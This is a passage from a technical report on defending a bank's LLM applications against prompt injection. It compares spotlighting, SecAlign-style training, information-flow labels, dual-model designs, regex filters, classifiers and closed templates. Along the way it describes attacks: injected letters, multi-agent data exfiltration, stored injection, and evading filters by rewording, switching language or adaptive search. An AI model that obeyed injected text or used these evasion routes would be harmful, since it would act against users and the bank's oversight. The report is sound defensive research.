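Hines and colleagues advise against delimiting, since an attacker who learns the symbols can include them in the text. They suggest generating a new random marker for every request. An attacker's chance of guessing a marker of *k* symbols, each chosen from *N* possible symbols, is 1/N^k, or about one in 24 million for five symbols chosen from thirty. This stops attackers from imitating the marker, but the model may still follow an instruction inside correctly marked text.

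It isn't clear why spotlighting works. Hines and colleagues thought it makes the boundary between instructions and data more obvious to the model. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a version that inserts a marker every eight characters in an e-mail's sender, subject and body. Experiments showed that this version worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of phrases that trigger an injection. If that is the main reason spotlighting works, it may be less effective against a hostile request in ordinary words than against a familiar attack phrase.

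Spotlighting is still a common baseline. *RAISED*, for example, compares its own training method with putting delimiters around every tool output. *Render Before Reading* (2026) describes a newer variant that turns untrusted text into an image, because models are less likely to follow instructions in images. This doesn't protect against attacks designed for images. Prompt-based defences have performed poorly against adaptive attackers. Munirathinam cites a 2025 study of eight indirect-injection defences, in which such attackers bypassed each one more than half the time. Marking text takes so little effort that the bank may as well do it for summaries, but it doesn't make a letter safe to give to a model that can move money.

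### Training the model to follow only one field

Marking relies on a model that was never trained to treat the marked text differently. *StruQ* adds that training. Its interface takes instructions and data as separate inputs, which software in front of the model puts into a fixed format. The model learns from examples to answer only the instruction.

*SecAlign* (2024) also shows the model what not to do. Each training example has an instruction, some data with an unrelated instruction inserted into it, and two answers. One example asks for a recipe and gives "omelette" as the data, along with a question about the origins of yoga. The good answer is a recipe, and the bad one is about yoga. Training then minimises this loss:

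loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(good) / π₀(good)) − log(π(bad) / π₀(bad))])

Here π is the probability of an answer under the model being trained, π₀ is its probability under the original model, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). The constant β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its original behaviour. At the start, the two models are identical, so the loss is 0.69. If the good answer becomes twice as likely and the bad one half as likely, the loss falls to 0.22 with β set to 1.

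In early tests, strong automated attacks succeeded 4% of the time against StruQ's model and never against SecAlign's. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) later measured attack success rates above 80% for StruQ and of 72% for SecAlign on a wider range of tasks.

In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) found a different problem when they applied SecAlign to a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. The share of AgentDojo tasks the agent completed fell from 59.8% to 6.2%. SecAlign's training examples always put the inserted instruction at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In an agent's prompt, the last instruction is often the user's own request, and the model returned an empty response.

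Meta-SecAlign puts the inserted instruction at the start of the data in about half of the training examples. It also uses answers that the original model wrote, rather than answers from an older model, to change the style of the replies as little as possible.

| Llama 3.3 70B | Untrained | SecAlign | Meta-SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo tasks completed | 59.8% | 6.2% | 84.5% |
| AgentDojo attacks that succeed | 14.7% | 0% | 1.9% |
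| Web tasks completed (WASP) | 62.2% | 45.9% | 59.5% |
| Attacks in plain text tasks that succeed (SEP) | 99.7% | 12.4% | 4.0% |
| Adaptive attacks that succeed (AlpacaFarm) | 98.1% | 53.8% | 47.1% |

SecAlign's perfect score against AgentDojo attacks means little, because an agent that does very little is difficult to hijack. *DefenseComposer* (2026) gives an even clearer example. On its version of AgentDojo, a smaller Llama model completed only 2 of 40 ordinary tasks, and no attack succeeded even without a defence. Meta-SecAlign's training didn't improve the completion rate, so the study left the smaller model out of its main comparison.

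Meta-SecAlign's gain in completed tasks is also unusual. The untrained Llama often failed to produce a usable tool call or repeated the same calls, and training happened to correct this. On three other models, including the more recent Qwen3.6-27B, training reduced the share of completed tasks by only one or two percentage points.

Two further tests are closer to the bank's letters. Chen and colleagues hid two to ten injections in each of 11,000 news articles, and the injections' success rate fell from 52.9% to zero. They also asked the models to rewrite sentences containing commands without obeying them. The trained model did this correctly 78.9% of the time, compared with 19.8% for the original. This suggests the trained model could summarise a customer's requests accurately without acting on them.

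Adaptive attackers still succeeded almost half the time, and Chen and colleagues say they haven't solved prompt injection. Their method also assumes the user is honest and the application puts the letter in the data field. If a developer pastes the letter into the user's message, the training gives no protection.

A bank can train a model this way only if it has the weights. If it uses a hosted model, it depends on the vendor's training, which may protect some tasks much better than others. When Chen and colleagues put injections in the output of a tool, attacks on GPT-5, a 2025 model, succeeded 0.2% of the time on AgentDojo but 52.6% of the time on the plain text tasks. The bank should therefore test a vendor's model on summaries of letters, even if its published results for agents are good.

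### Signing and labelling by origin

The bank can attach a digital signature to each part of a prompt. Like the hash of an approved template, a signature reveals any change to the text. It also shows who signed the text, because only the holder of a secret key can create it. The bank's website could also sign each letter to prove which customer's account sent it.

A signature doesn't make a customer's letter harmless, because the customer may be the attacker or may have innocently forwarded someone else's letter. It also doesn't change how the model processes the text, so signing helps only if the application treats text differently depending on its origin.

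Information-flow control is a systematic way of doing that. The application gives each piece of data an integrity label, either trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, such as a list of the people who may read it. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), anything derived from two sources *x* and *y* gets the combination of their labels, called the join:

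label(z) = label(x) ⊔ label(y)

The join of a trusted and an untrusted label is untrusted. For lists of readers, it is the people who appear on both lists. If the bank's assistant summarises a letter together with internal notes about the case, the labels combine like this:

| Text | Integrity | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's letter | Untrusted | Customer, service team |
| Notes on the case | Trusted | Service team, fraud team |
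| Summary of both | Untrusted | Service team |

The application then checks these labels before every action. *Flowsh* (2026), which adds labels to an agent's command line, allows data to leave only if every recipient is allowed to read it. This rule would stop the assistant from e-mailing the summary to the customer, who isn't allowed to read the notes. A second rule blocks important actions when untrusted text has influenced them. A looser policy requires only one of the two rules to hold, so the assistant could send the notes to someone who isn't allowed to read them, but only if no untrusted text had influenced that decision.

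These checks are ordinary code, so an attacker can't use persuasive text to change their decisions. Their weak point is the model. *Sightline* (2026) explains that an analysis can follow data through a normal program's code, but no code describes what happens to data inside an LLM. If the application ignores the connection between the model's input and output, it loses track of untrusted data. If it gives the output the combined labels of everything in the prompt, it misses nothing, but the labels spread to text that the letter never influenced.

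Suppose an employee asks the assistant to summarise a letter and then, in the same conversation, to e-mail meeting notes to a colleague. Because the letter is still in the prompt, everything the model produces is untrusted, and the rule blocks the e-mail. To avoid this, the application has to keep the letter out of the prompt in which the model chooses its actions.

### Keeping the letter from the model that acts

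Willison's dual-model pattern, which dates from 2023, uses two models. A planner receives the employee's request and can use tools, but never reads untrusted text. A second model, in quarantine, reads the letter but has no tools. If the employee asks for a summary to go to the branch manager, the planner might write this short program:

`letter = fetch_letter(case)`
`summary = quarantined_model("Summarise in three sentences", letter)`
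`send(branch_manager, summary)`

The planner uses the names "letter" and "summary" without access to the text they stand for. The program is fixed before the letter is read, so an instruction in the letter can't add another recipient or a payment.

Injected text can still affect the summary. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses the pattern formally and concludes that an injection cannot add actions but can make an answer wrong, which the program then uses. In one of its examples, the quarantined model copies private notes into a reply, and the program sends it. The false claim about a refund could reach the branch manager in the same way.

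CaMeL builds on this pattern by having the planner write Python and recording where every value came from. It checks a security policy before each tool call, so it can prevent a leak like the one in that example. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance.

Tracking the data may not be enough if the program makes choices based on it. For example, a program might send one standard reply if the quarantined model classifies the letter as a complaint and another if it doesn't. Neither reply contains words from the letter, so neither gets an untrusted label, even though the letter's contents determined which one the customer received. The application has to label the choice as untrusted, as well as the text.

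*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) adds labels to the two-model design in a system called FIDES. FIDES hides data from the planner only when reading it would change the planner's label and so restrict its later actions. The quarantined model can also be limited to a fixed output format. At the bank, it might have to classify each letter as a complaint, a change of address, a bereavement or something else. A hostile letter can then cause only a wrong choice, as with the selector that picks an approved template.

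A fixed format doesn't help with the summary itself, because a summary is free text. The application can show it to an employee or send it to a permitted recipient, but it should not give it to the planner.

Costa and colleagues also explain which tasks the planner can do without reading the data. If S(d) is the set of action sequences that complete the task when the data is *d*, the task is data-independent when at least one sequence works for all possible data:

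S(d₁) ∩ S(d₂) ∩ S(d₃) ∩ … ≠ ∅

"Send the manager a summary of this letter" meets this condition because the same three steps work for any letter, but "Do what the customer asks in this letter" doesn't, because the right action depends on the letter. For such tasks, the bank must decide how much the letter should influence what happens. With the four categories, the letter can influence only which of four approved procedures the application starts.

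FIDES stopped every attack in the AgentDojo benchmark when its policy checks were on. Without such checks, attacks succeeded against every design that Costa and colleagues tested, including FIDES. With the checks on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent with GPT-4o and 16% more with o1, because it could hide untrusted text and keep working. With the checks off, its added mechanisms made it complete 6.3% fewer. Both models are old, and newer ones may handle these mechanisms better.

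CaMeL's protection can fail when one agent passes text to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system in which one agent looked up job applicants in a database, a second coordinated the work and a third sent messages. CaMeL protected each agent. The coordinator never read the hostile text in the database, but it included that text in its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as trusted and sent the applicants' details to an outside address.

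In a larger test without security policies, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% when CaMeL protected each agent separately. The rate fell to 0.0% when agents passed trusted instructions and untrusted data to each other through separate channels. That last drop is small, but an attacker who knows that a system lacks separate channels can target that weakness. Separate channels also reduced the number of completed tasks, though only modestly for the strongest models.

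Storage creates a similar gap. Suppose the assistant saves its summary of a letter in the customer's record. A different template later retrieves the record, and the application treats it as the bank's own text. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) call this stored injection in *DualView*. Their system keeps two versions of each file. People and ordinary programs get the original text, while the agent gets symbols in place of untrusted passages, even when it reopens a file it wrote. In their tests, DualView blocked every attack, and the agent remained about as useful as an unprotected one. They designed it for personal assistants such as OpenClaw, but a bank could do something similar by labeling untrusted passages and storing the labels with the text in the customer's record.

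Separating instructions from data doesn't stop false data from misleading a model. CompSec Lab, a research group at Seoul National University, planted one fake product review on a page and got three web agents to click buttons that their users hadn't intended. A customer can also mislead a model by lying in a letter, as they could mislead an employee.

### Finding free text in an application's code

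A bank with hundreds of templates may not know which ones carry outside text. A slot that looks closed may take its value from a customer's display name or a saved summary. Programmers can look for these cases with taint analysis, which marks data from untrusted sources and follows it through the code to the places where it could do harm.

Psalm's *TaintedLlmPrompt* documents a simple version for PHP. The tool warns the developer whenever user-controlled input can reach an LLM's prompt. The warning adds nothing for the letter template, because the developer put the slot there on purpose. It is much more useful for templates that should have only closed slots, where it may reveal a mistake.

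TaintP2X, a tool from He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TaintP2X*, mostly works on the other side of the model. It treats the model's output as untrusted and looks for places where a program uses it to run code, open files, query a database or contact another server. It works in three steps:

1. It finds the program's calls to LLMs from a list of 97 known interfaces, and uses an LLM to recognise functions that developers have written around them.
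2. It follows the output of each call through the program to any of 236 sensitive functions.
3. It uses an LLM to discard paths where the program checks the output adequately, or where the prompt consists only of fixed text and so gives an attacker no way in.

The tool found 27 of 35 known vulnerabilities. In 4,772 popular open-source projects, it reported 101 suspicious paths across 75 projects. The researchers sent 40 reports to developers, who had confirmed seven and fixed five by the time of publication. In one project, the developers had tried to secure the model's code with a deny-list of dangerous functions, but the list omitted others that could do the same damage.

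Checking whether the prompt contains outside text slightly improved the tool's precision, from 64% (85 real problems among 132 flagged cases) to 68% (78 among 114). The check removed eleven false alarms from the results, but also seven real problems. The tool works only on Python and can miss connections that a program creates while running, so a clean result doesn't prove that a template is closed.

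Even a correct trace doesn't show how much of the letter gets through the model. The model may copy whole sentences into a summary, but very little gets through if it can only return one of four categories. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (2026) tries to predict whether text in a given slot can pass through the model and reach a dangerous operation. GPT-5.5 reached an F1 of only 0.50 on this task when given the source code, the template and an example of the output. The bank would do better to restrict the output of its most sensitive templates to listed values than to rely on such a prediction.

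## Which technique is most precise, which is hardest to bypass, and what does combining them add?

No published study appears to test all three techniques on the same traffic. Several studies compare two of them or build parts of all three into one product, so any ranking has to rely on tests that used different data.

The usual tests for injection detectors don't suit closed templates, because they consist of free-text messages and an application with only menus and date fields has nowhere to enter them. The main test in this section has 248 attacks and 276 harmless prompts. A closed template would refuse all 524, giving a recall of 100%, a false-positive rate of 100% and a precision of 47%. These figures don't measure how well the template would serve customers looking up a fee.

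### The Mirror study

Corll's Mirror study, released in March 2026, is the clearest comparison of patterns and classifiers. It covers 75 hand-written regex patterns, a small linear classifier, and the 22-million-parameter version of Prompt Guard 2, Meta's ready-made detector.

The linear classifier breaks a prompt into overlapping runs of three to five characters. Training gives each of up to 15,000 runs a weight *w*, and the classifier adds up the weights of the runs that occur:

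score = b + Σ wᵢxᵢ

Here xᵢ is 1 if run *i* occurs in the prompt and 0 if it doesn't, and *b* is a constant. The classifier blocks the prompt if the score is above zero. Because the runs are short, a word with one altered letter can still add to the score.

Corll sorted the examples by eight kinds of attack and four languages (English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic). Each of the 32 combinations was meant to have attacks and harmless prompts of similar topic, format and length. Public sources supplied enough for 31 of them, about 5,000 examples in all. Corll set the 524 test cases aside before training and compared hashes to make sure none were also in the training data.

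| Detector | Precision | Recall | Harmless prompts blocked | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 regex patterns | 99.2% | 14.1% | not reported | under 1 ms |
| Linear classifier | 88.5% | 96.0% | 31 of 276 (11.2%) | 0.13 ms |
| Prompt Guard 2 22M | 88.7% | 44.4% | 14 of 276 (5.1%) | 49 ms |

The regex patterns' 99.2% precision can't come from these 524 cases. A recall of 14.1% means the patterns caught 35 of the 248 attacks. Their precision would be 100% with no wrong blocks and 97% (35/36) with one. A precision of 99.2% requires at least a hundred correct blocks, so the figure probably comes from a larger test set. Corll's earlier test sets had 1,875 and 2,386 cases. The patterns may have been tested on different prompts from the two classifiers, but the gap in recall is so wide that the ranking would probably be the same if all three were tested on the same prompts.

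The comparison also gave the linear classifier an advantage over Prompt Guard 2. Its training data covered the same languages and kinds of attack as the test, whereas Corll ran Prompt Guard 2 as supplied, at its default threshold. The result is good evidence that a tiny model can beat a larger general one on the languages and kinds of attack it was trained on, but not that linear classifiers are better in general.

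In an earlier version of the study, Corll varied the share of training data that came from the matched collection. As that share went from 0% to 100%, the linear classifier's F1 rose steadily from 0.788 to 0.837. Corll also found that 18.6% of the test cases for an early baseline were in its training data, which would have greatly inflated its measured performance.

The linear classifier wrongly flagged 51.9% of harmless documents about security, such as white papers and reports that quote attacks. Prompt Guard 2 flagged 21.3%. Raising the linear classifier's threshold cut its rate to 12.3%, but Corll doesn't report how many attacks it would then miss. PIDS-Bench found the same weakness in other detectors.

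### Precision when attacks are rare

Nearly half the prompts in the Mirror test are attacks. If only one request in a thousand is an attack, the same detectors would produce these results on 100,000 requests:

| Detector | Attacks blocked, of 100 | Legitimate requests blocked, of 99,900 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 regex patterns | 14 | about 100 | about 12% |
| Linear classifier | 96 | about 11,200 | 0.8% |
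| Prompt Guard 2 22M | 44 | about 5,100 | 0.9% |

The regex row assumes that the unknown test set had about the same mix of attacks and harmless prompts as the 524 cases. If so, the regex patterns were more than ten times as precise as either classifier, but seven out of eight prompts they blocked would still be harmless.

A bank's customers would probably trigger fewer false alarms than these rates suggest, because the harmless prompts in the Mirror test include text about security. But the rates would have to be far lower before either classifier could safely block requests without a second check.

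A current frontier model used as the classifier can still flag many harmless inputs. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2026) tested detectors on pairs of web pages that differ only in whether they contain an injection. On pages supplied as HTML, GPT-6 Astra caught about 97% of the attacks but flagged 14.3% of the harmless versions. A detector with 0.8 billion parameters, trained on other pairs from the same collection, caught 98% and flagged only 1.35%. If one page in a thousand contained an attack, precision would be about 0.7% for GPT-6 Astra and 7% for the small detector. The small detector's false-positive rate rose to 7.4% on pages converted to plain Markdown.

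### A second comparison, with students as the attackers

In *Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors*, Maiorano (2026) ran several filters on the same 480 artificial queries to a programming tutor. In 369 of them, a student tries to make the tutor break its rules, usually to get a finished solution. The other 111 are ordinary questions. The open-source framework NeMo Guardrails used GPT-4.1 to judge each query.

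| Filter | Attacks admitted | Legitimate queries blocked | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 regex patterns | 69.7% | 0 of 111 | 0.03 ms |
| Patterns and structural checks | 46.3% | 0 of 111 | 2.5 ms |
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | 38.5% | 4 of 111 | 74 ms |
| NeMo Guardrails, balanced | 0% | 18 of 111 | 1,471 ms |
| NeMo Guardrails, permissive | 2.4% | 0 of 111 | about 1,670 ms |

The structural checks put the student's text between delimiters, strip control characters, limit the length and verify that the output has the expected fields. This setup is a template with a free-text slot, so it isn't a test of closed templates.

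Maiorano favours combining patterns with structural checks because this blocked no legitimate queries and added little delay. The more detailed results weaken that case. With its threshold raised slightly, Prompt Guard 2 also blocked no legitimate queries and admitted only 40.7% of attacks. The permissive LLM judge did far better still. The patterns are better only on speed and cost; the balanced judge cost $12.50 per thousand queries. With only 111 legitimate queries tested, blocking none is also compatible with a true false-positive rate of over 2%.

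Maiorano tried the 171 student attacks that got past the combined filter on a GPT-4.1 tutor, and none succeeded. The model provider's own filter stopped 71, and the tutor refused or redirected the other 100.

In both studies, patterns had the highest precision and the lowest recall, but the size of the gap depends on the attacks in the test. Recall for prompt-shield's patterns ranged from 1.7% to 97.8%. The ranking applies only to detecting injection, not to detecting card numbers or requests for advice.

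### What a bypass requires

An attacker can get past a list of patterns by saying the same thing in words that aren't on the list. This takes no technical skill, and users can do it without intending to evade the filter, for instance by writing in another language. Maiorano's combined filter let through 25.1% of the English attacks and 73.5% of the Portuguese ones, even though it included Portuguese patterns. It stopped every English attempt to give the tutor a new role and none of the Portuguese ones.

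To bypass a classifier, an attacker needs a message that scores like ordinary text, usually because it has little in common with the attacks in the training data. That is harder to plan, because there is no list of blocked patterns to read and avoid. But an attacker who can see the verdicts can find one by trial and error, and one who knows which public model the bank uses can search on a private copy. Adaptive testing has generally found that a defense's success against fixed attacks is a poor predictor of its success against attackers who revise them. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen and colleagues report that injections which worked on only a few percent of tasks reached success rates of up to 95.41% after revision.

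With a closed template, the attacker has no wording to refine. A bypass requires a flaw in the validation code, in the template, or in the bank's assumption about which values outsiders can change. The attacker may find none, and repeating the attempt doesn't make success more likely. Correcting a flaw such as a faulty date parser closes that route for every attacker, while adding a regex pattern stops only the wordings that match it.

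A validation rule can fail simply because it checks the wrong thing. In *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, Singh and Srinivasa (2026) studied a coding agent that could upload reports to one approved service. The rule checked the destination but not the contents, so it allowed the upload even when an injected instruction had added a secret to the report. Another rule blocked any upload containing a complete line from the secrets file, but two attacks bypassed it by sending only part of the line.

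Singh and Srinivasa then allowed only the exact approved text. This blocked both runs of an attack, but also both runs of a harmless upload with slightly different formatting. Standardising the formatting before the comparison let the harmless upload through and still blocked the attack. The experiment covered only one attack and one harmless task, but it illustrates a usual problem with exact allowlists, which is that they block harmless variations, and a simple way to reduce it. Similarly, checking a prompt template's identifier is not enough if a caller can add text elsewhere in the request.

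Once a template has a free-text slot, the attacker can work on the wording again. The spotlighting experiments showed that real models can follow instructions even inside marked blocks. *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) tested CV screening with 104 documents and found that filters alone left 16.7% of attacks effective, while putting the candidate's text in a marked block left none. But it used a simulated screening model, a program that looks for instructions to obey only outside the marked block, so no attack inside the block could succeed. The result therefore can't establish that a free-text slot is hard to bypass.

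### The three techniques compared

The table applies to hostile instructions. "Measured" means a published test supports the entry, and "argued" means the entry follows from how the technique works. The measured figures come from different tests, so small differences between them mean little.

| | Regex filter | Intent classifier | Closed template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Measured: 99.2% (Corll), 100% (Maiorano) | Measured: 88.5% and 88.7% (Corll), 98% for Prompt Guard 2 (Maiorano) | Argued: no single figure, because it depends on how many customers need something outside the templates |
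| Recall | Measured: 14.1% (Corll), 30.4% (Maiorano) | Measured: 44.4% and 96.0% (Corll), 61.5% for Prompt Guard 2 (Maiorano) | Argued: 100% if the validation is correct |
| What a bypass requires | Measured in part: different wording or another language | Argued: text that scores like an ordinary message | Argued: a flaw in the validation, the template or the data it fetches |
| Speed | Measured: 0.03 ms (Maiorano) | Measured: 0.13 ms for a linear model, 49 to 74 ms for Prompt Guard 2, about 1.5 seconds for an LLM judge | Argued: about as fast as a regex, plus the time to select a template |
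| Upkeep | Argued: new patterns for new wordings and languages | Measured in part: new examples, and a new threshold for each application | Argued: new templates for new requests, and fresh tests when the model changes |
| Cost to legitimate users | Measured: 0 of 111 queries blocked (Maiorano) | Measured: 5.1% and 11.2% of harmless prompts blocked, and up to 51.9% of documents about security (Corll) | Argued: no answer to any request without a template |

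Most of the entries for closed templates rest on argument rather than measurement, and some are more certain than others. If the bank's application can produce only 720 prompts, it follows logically that a customer can't add another. But no study of such a system has measured how often real validation code has flaws or what share of customers would give up on the menus.

Maintaining a classifier means adding harmless examples to its training data as well as newly discovered attacks. Kale and Vishwanath, who found that thresholds don't carry over between applications, also tested a detector trained on harmless notices in one format. It flagged 11% of new notices in that format, but 49% of harmless notices in two other formats that had appeared only in attacks in its training data. Harmless examples in one format therefore only partly make up for missing ones in another.

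### The arithmetic of two checks

Suppose two checks examine the same text and either can block it. An attack gets through only if both miss it. If their errors are independent, the miss rates multiply, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out. A legitimate request gets through only if neither check flags it, so the false alarms accumulate:

combined recall = 1 − (1 − recall₁) × (1 − recall₂)

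combined false-positive rate = 1 − (1 − rate₁) × (1 − rate₂)

For example, the bank's patterns might catch 50% of attacks and wrongly block 1% of legitimate requests, while its classifier catches 80% and wrongly blocks 5%. Together they would catch 90% of attacks and wrongly block 5.95% of legitimate requests.

The combination has better recall than either check but worse precision than both. With one attack per thousand requests, precision is 4.8% for the patterns alone, 1.6% for the classifier alone and 1.5% for the pair. The bank could instead block a request only when both checks flag it. That would lower recall to 40%, but it would also reduce the false-positive rate to 0.05% and raise precision to 44%.

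| Rule | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at 1 attack in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns alone | 50% | 1% | 4.8% |
| Classifier alone | 80% | 5% | 1.6% |
| Block if either flags the request | 90% | 5.95% | 1.5% |
| Block only if both flag it | 40% | 0.05% | 44% |

Requiring both checks to agree before blocking an input makes sense where a wrong block would be harmful and another control limits the damage from a miss. Where a single miss would be serious, it is safer to let either check block an input on its own, provided the bank can handle the false alarms.

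A weak check adds little to a strong one. In the Mirror test, the linear classifier missed ten attacks. If the regex patterns caught 14.1% of those, they would catch one or two, raising recall by about half a percentage point. The patterns could still be worth keeping because an engineer can add a rule within minutes of an incident.

### Shared blind spots

Independence is often a poor assumption. An attack in a language that neither check handles well will probably get past both, and so will one placed after the point where both stop reading. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula for two checks on the same input, with miss rates *p₁* and *p₂*:

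share missed by both = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

The correlation *ρ* measures how strongly the misses of the two checks coincide. It is zero if they are independent. For the bank's two checks, the miss rates are 50% and 20%, and the square root works out at 0.2:

| Correlation between misses | Missed by both | Combined recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 16% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 80% |

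At a correlation of 0.5, the highest possible with these miss rates, the patterns miss everything the classifier misses. Combining them would then give the bank the same recall as the classifier alone, with false alarms from both.

Adding more checks doesn't solve this. *SAGE* (2026), which presents a safety architecture for generative AI, proves that the guaranteed miss rate of a stack can't fall below the probability of a failure that affects every layer. If 3% of the attacks on the bank are in a language that none of its filters covers, a tenth filter with the same gap won't catch them. A filter built for that language would help far more.

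*Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) lists as an open question whether the protective layers of AI agents fail independently enough to provide real assurance. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, partly answers this for regex rules paired with an LLM. The test used 560 agent actions that a safe system should block, such as deleting a production database. A layer of 174 regex rules examined the text of every action, as did each of several LLM judges.

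| Pair of checks | Missed by each alone | Missed by both if independent | Missed by both in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regex rules and an LLM judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two LLM judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The rules and the judge behaved almost exactly as independent checks would. Two judges left nearly five times as many misses as the multiplication predicts. Yang expresses this as the number of independent layers that would produce the same result:

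equivalent layers = ln(share missed by all) / ln(g)

Here *g* is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates. The two judges are equivalent to ln(0.052) / ln(0.105), or about 1.3, independent layers, so the second judge added roughly a third of a layer. The rules and one judge are equivalent to about 2.1 layers.

A check's score on its own poorly predicted what it added to other checks. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's misses from 13.9% to 11.1%, but they caught nothing that a panel of three judges had missed. A crude list of 50 patterns, which missed 85.7% of the actions by itself, caught a few that the panels missed. A bank choosing a second filter should therefore test it on the attacks that the first one misses, because its average score on a public benchmark won't show how many of those it catches.

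Yang's results may overstate how well the rules work. The developers had tuned the rules on part of the data and added more when other cases exposed gaps. On a third set, about cloud systems and other areas the default rules didn't target, the rules missed 52.9%. The test also covers commands and tool calls, which have more regular wording than customers' messages. No attacker in the test adapted to the filters, whereas a person who can revise an attack will look for the inputs that both checks miss, however few there are.

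### Published combinations

Two studies of combined prompt filters report results that can't all be right. Alzahrani (2026) tested patterns, a small BERT classifier and a hybrid that blocks a prompt if either flags it, in *PromptGuard a structured framework for injection resilient language models*. On 1,000 mixed prompts, the patterns had 82% precision and 75% recall, the classifier 85% and 88%, and the hybrid 92% and 90%.

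Those figures imply that, for every 100 attacks, the patterns caught 75 and raised about 16 false alarms. The hybrid must raise at least those 16, because it blocks everything the patterns block. It caught 90 attacks, so its precision can't exceed 90 / 106, or about 85%. The reported gain in recall is plausible, but the gain in precision is impossible under the stated rule. Alzahrani tested the third component, which separates system and user text into labelled fields, on a different dataset. It lowered attack success on GPT-4 from 29.3% to 16.1%, but the user's field took free text, so this result doesn't show how well closed templates work either.

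Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots*, come closest to combining all three techniques in one test. Their first layer screens the user's message with patterns and a classifier. The second labels each segment of the prompt by origin, tells the model which labels carry authority and scans retrieved documents for known attacks. The third checks the model's answer. They report every combination of layers, averaged over GPT-4o and two small open models:

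| Layers | Attacks that succeed | Expected if layers were independent | Harmless queries blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | | 0% |
| Input screening | 44.2% | | 5.1% |
| Labelled segments | 51.8% | | 1.3% |
| Input screening and labelled segments | 31.5% | 32.1% | 5.8% |
| All three | 11.3% | 17.3% | 4.8% |

Input screening combined with labelled segments, the most relevant pair here, did about as well as would be expected if the two layers failed independently. That makes sense because the first layer checks only the user's message, while the second mainly guards against instructions in documents.

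In the last row, the share of harmless queries blocked falls from 5.1% to 4.8%. That is impossible if any layer can block a query, because three layers must block at least as many harmless queries as the first one alone. Ahmed and colleagues explain that the second layer leaves fewer attacks for the third to examine, but that doesn't affect harmless queries. They also say that the combined effect exceeds the sum of the separate ones, but in their own figures the separate reductions add up to 79.6 percentage points and the combined reduction is 60.1. The study is still useful for its timings: 2.1 milliseconds for the patterns, 18.4 for the classifier and 1.8 for assembling the labelled prompt.

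Combining filters can also produce more false alarms than their separate error rates predict. For a stack of seven safeguards against requests for harmful content, Alotaibi and Ahmed expected 60% of legitimate requests to be refused, based on each safeguard's separate results, but the stack refused 83%. Some safeguards change the text before the next one processes it, so error rates measured separately no longer apply. The bank would have the same problem if it masked names and numbers and then passed the result to a classifier trained on unmasked messages. It has to measure false alarms on the assembled system.

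### Using templates to reduce what the filters read

Closed templates complement the other techniques by reducing the amount of free text that needs examining, rather than by examining the same text again.

The bank's original filter, with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, had a precision of about 8% on 100,000 requests that included 100 attacks. If closed templates handle 95,000 of the legitimate requests, and only the other 4,900 and the 100 attacks go through a free-text slot, the filter still catches 90 attacks but raises 49 false alarms instead of 999. Its precision rises to 90 / 139, or 65%, without any change to the filter.

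Real gains would probably be smaller, because a larger share of the remaining messages would be benign but hard to classify. Even if the false-positive rate on these messages were five times as high, precision would be about 27%, more than three times the original figure.

It also helps to run the filters only on the contents of the slot. The bank's fixed text may tell the model to ignore any instructions in a customer's letter, and a pattern or classifier applied to the whole prompt could wrongly flag that sentence as an attack.

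### When to run cheap checks first

If either of two checks can block and neither changes the text, their order doesn't affect which requests get through. It affects only the time and cost. When the second check runs only on requests that the first passes on, the average time is

average time = t₁ + share passed on × t₂

Running the patterns first saves little on normal traffic. By the earlier estimate, the 75 patterns would block about one request in a thousand, and the slow check would still run on the rest. The saving is larger during an attack. In Maiorano's test set, where 77% of queries were hostile, the patterns alone blocked 23% of all queries.

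Letting the faster check also admit requests saves more time. If the bank used Corll's linear classifier first and sent only flagged requests to an LLM judge, the judge would process about 11% of the traffic. Based on the times from the two studies, the average check would take about 170 milliseconds instead of 1,471. If the balanced judge's false-positive rate of 16.2% also held for the flagged requests, the pair would wrongly block 1.8% of legitimate requests, compared with 11.2% for the linear classifier alone. The 1.8% figure is optimistic, because messages that one check misclassifies are more likely than average to be misclassified by the other.

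The drawback is that requests admitted by the linear classifier get no second check, so the 4% of attacks it misses get through however good the judge is. The first check in such a cascade therefore needs high recall, and its false alarms matter much less. With regex patterns for injection, by contrast, a match can justify an immediate block, but a request that matches none of them may still be unsafe. Corll's own system normalises the text, then runs the linear classifier, and then the patterns.

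When nearly every request needs both checks, the bank can run them at the same time. The customer then waits only for the slower one, although the bank pays for both on every request.

If the LLM judge runs on another company's servers, the bank has to check inputs for confidential data such as card numbers, credentials and code names on its own systems first, even if a different order would be faster. PayPal's gateway runs its data-protection checks this way. Template validation should also come before the judge.
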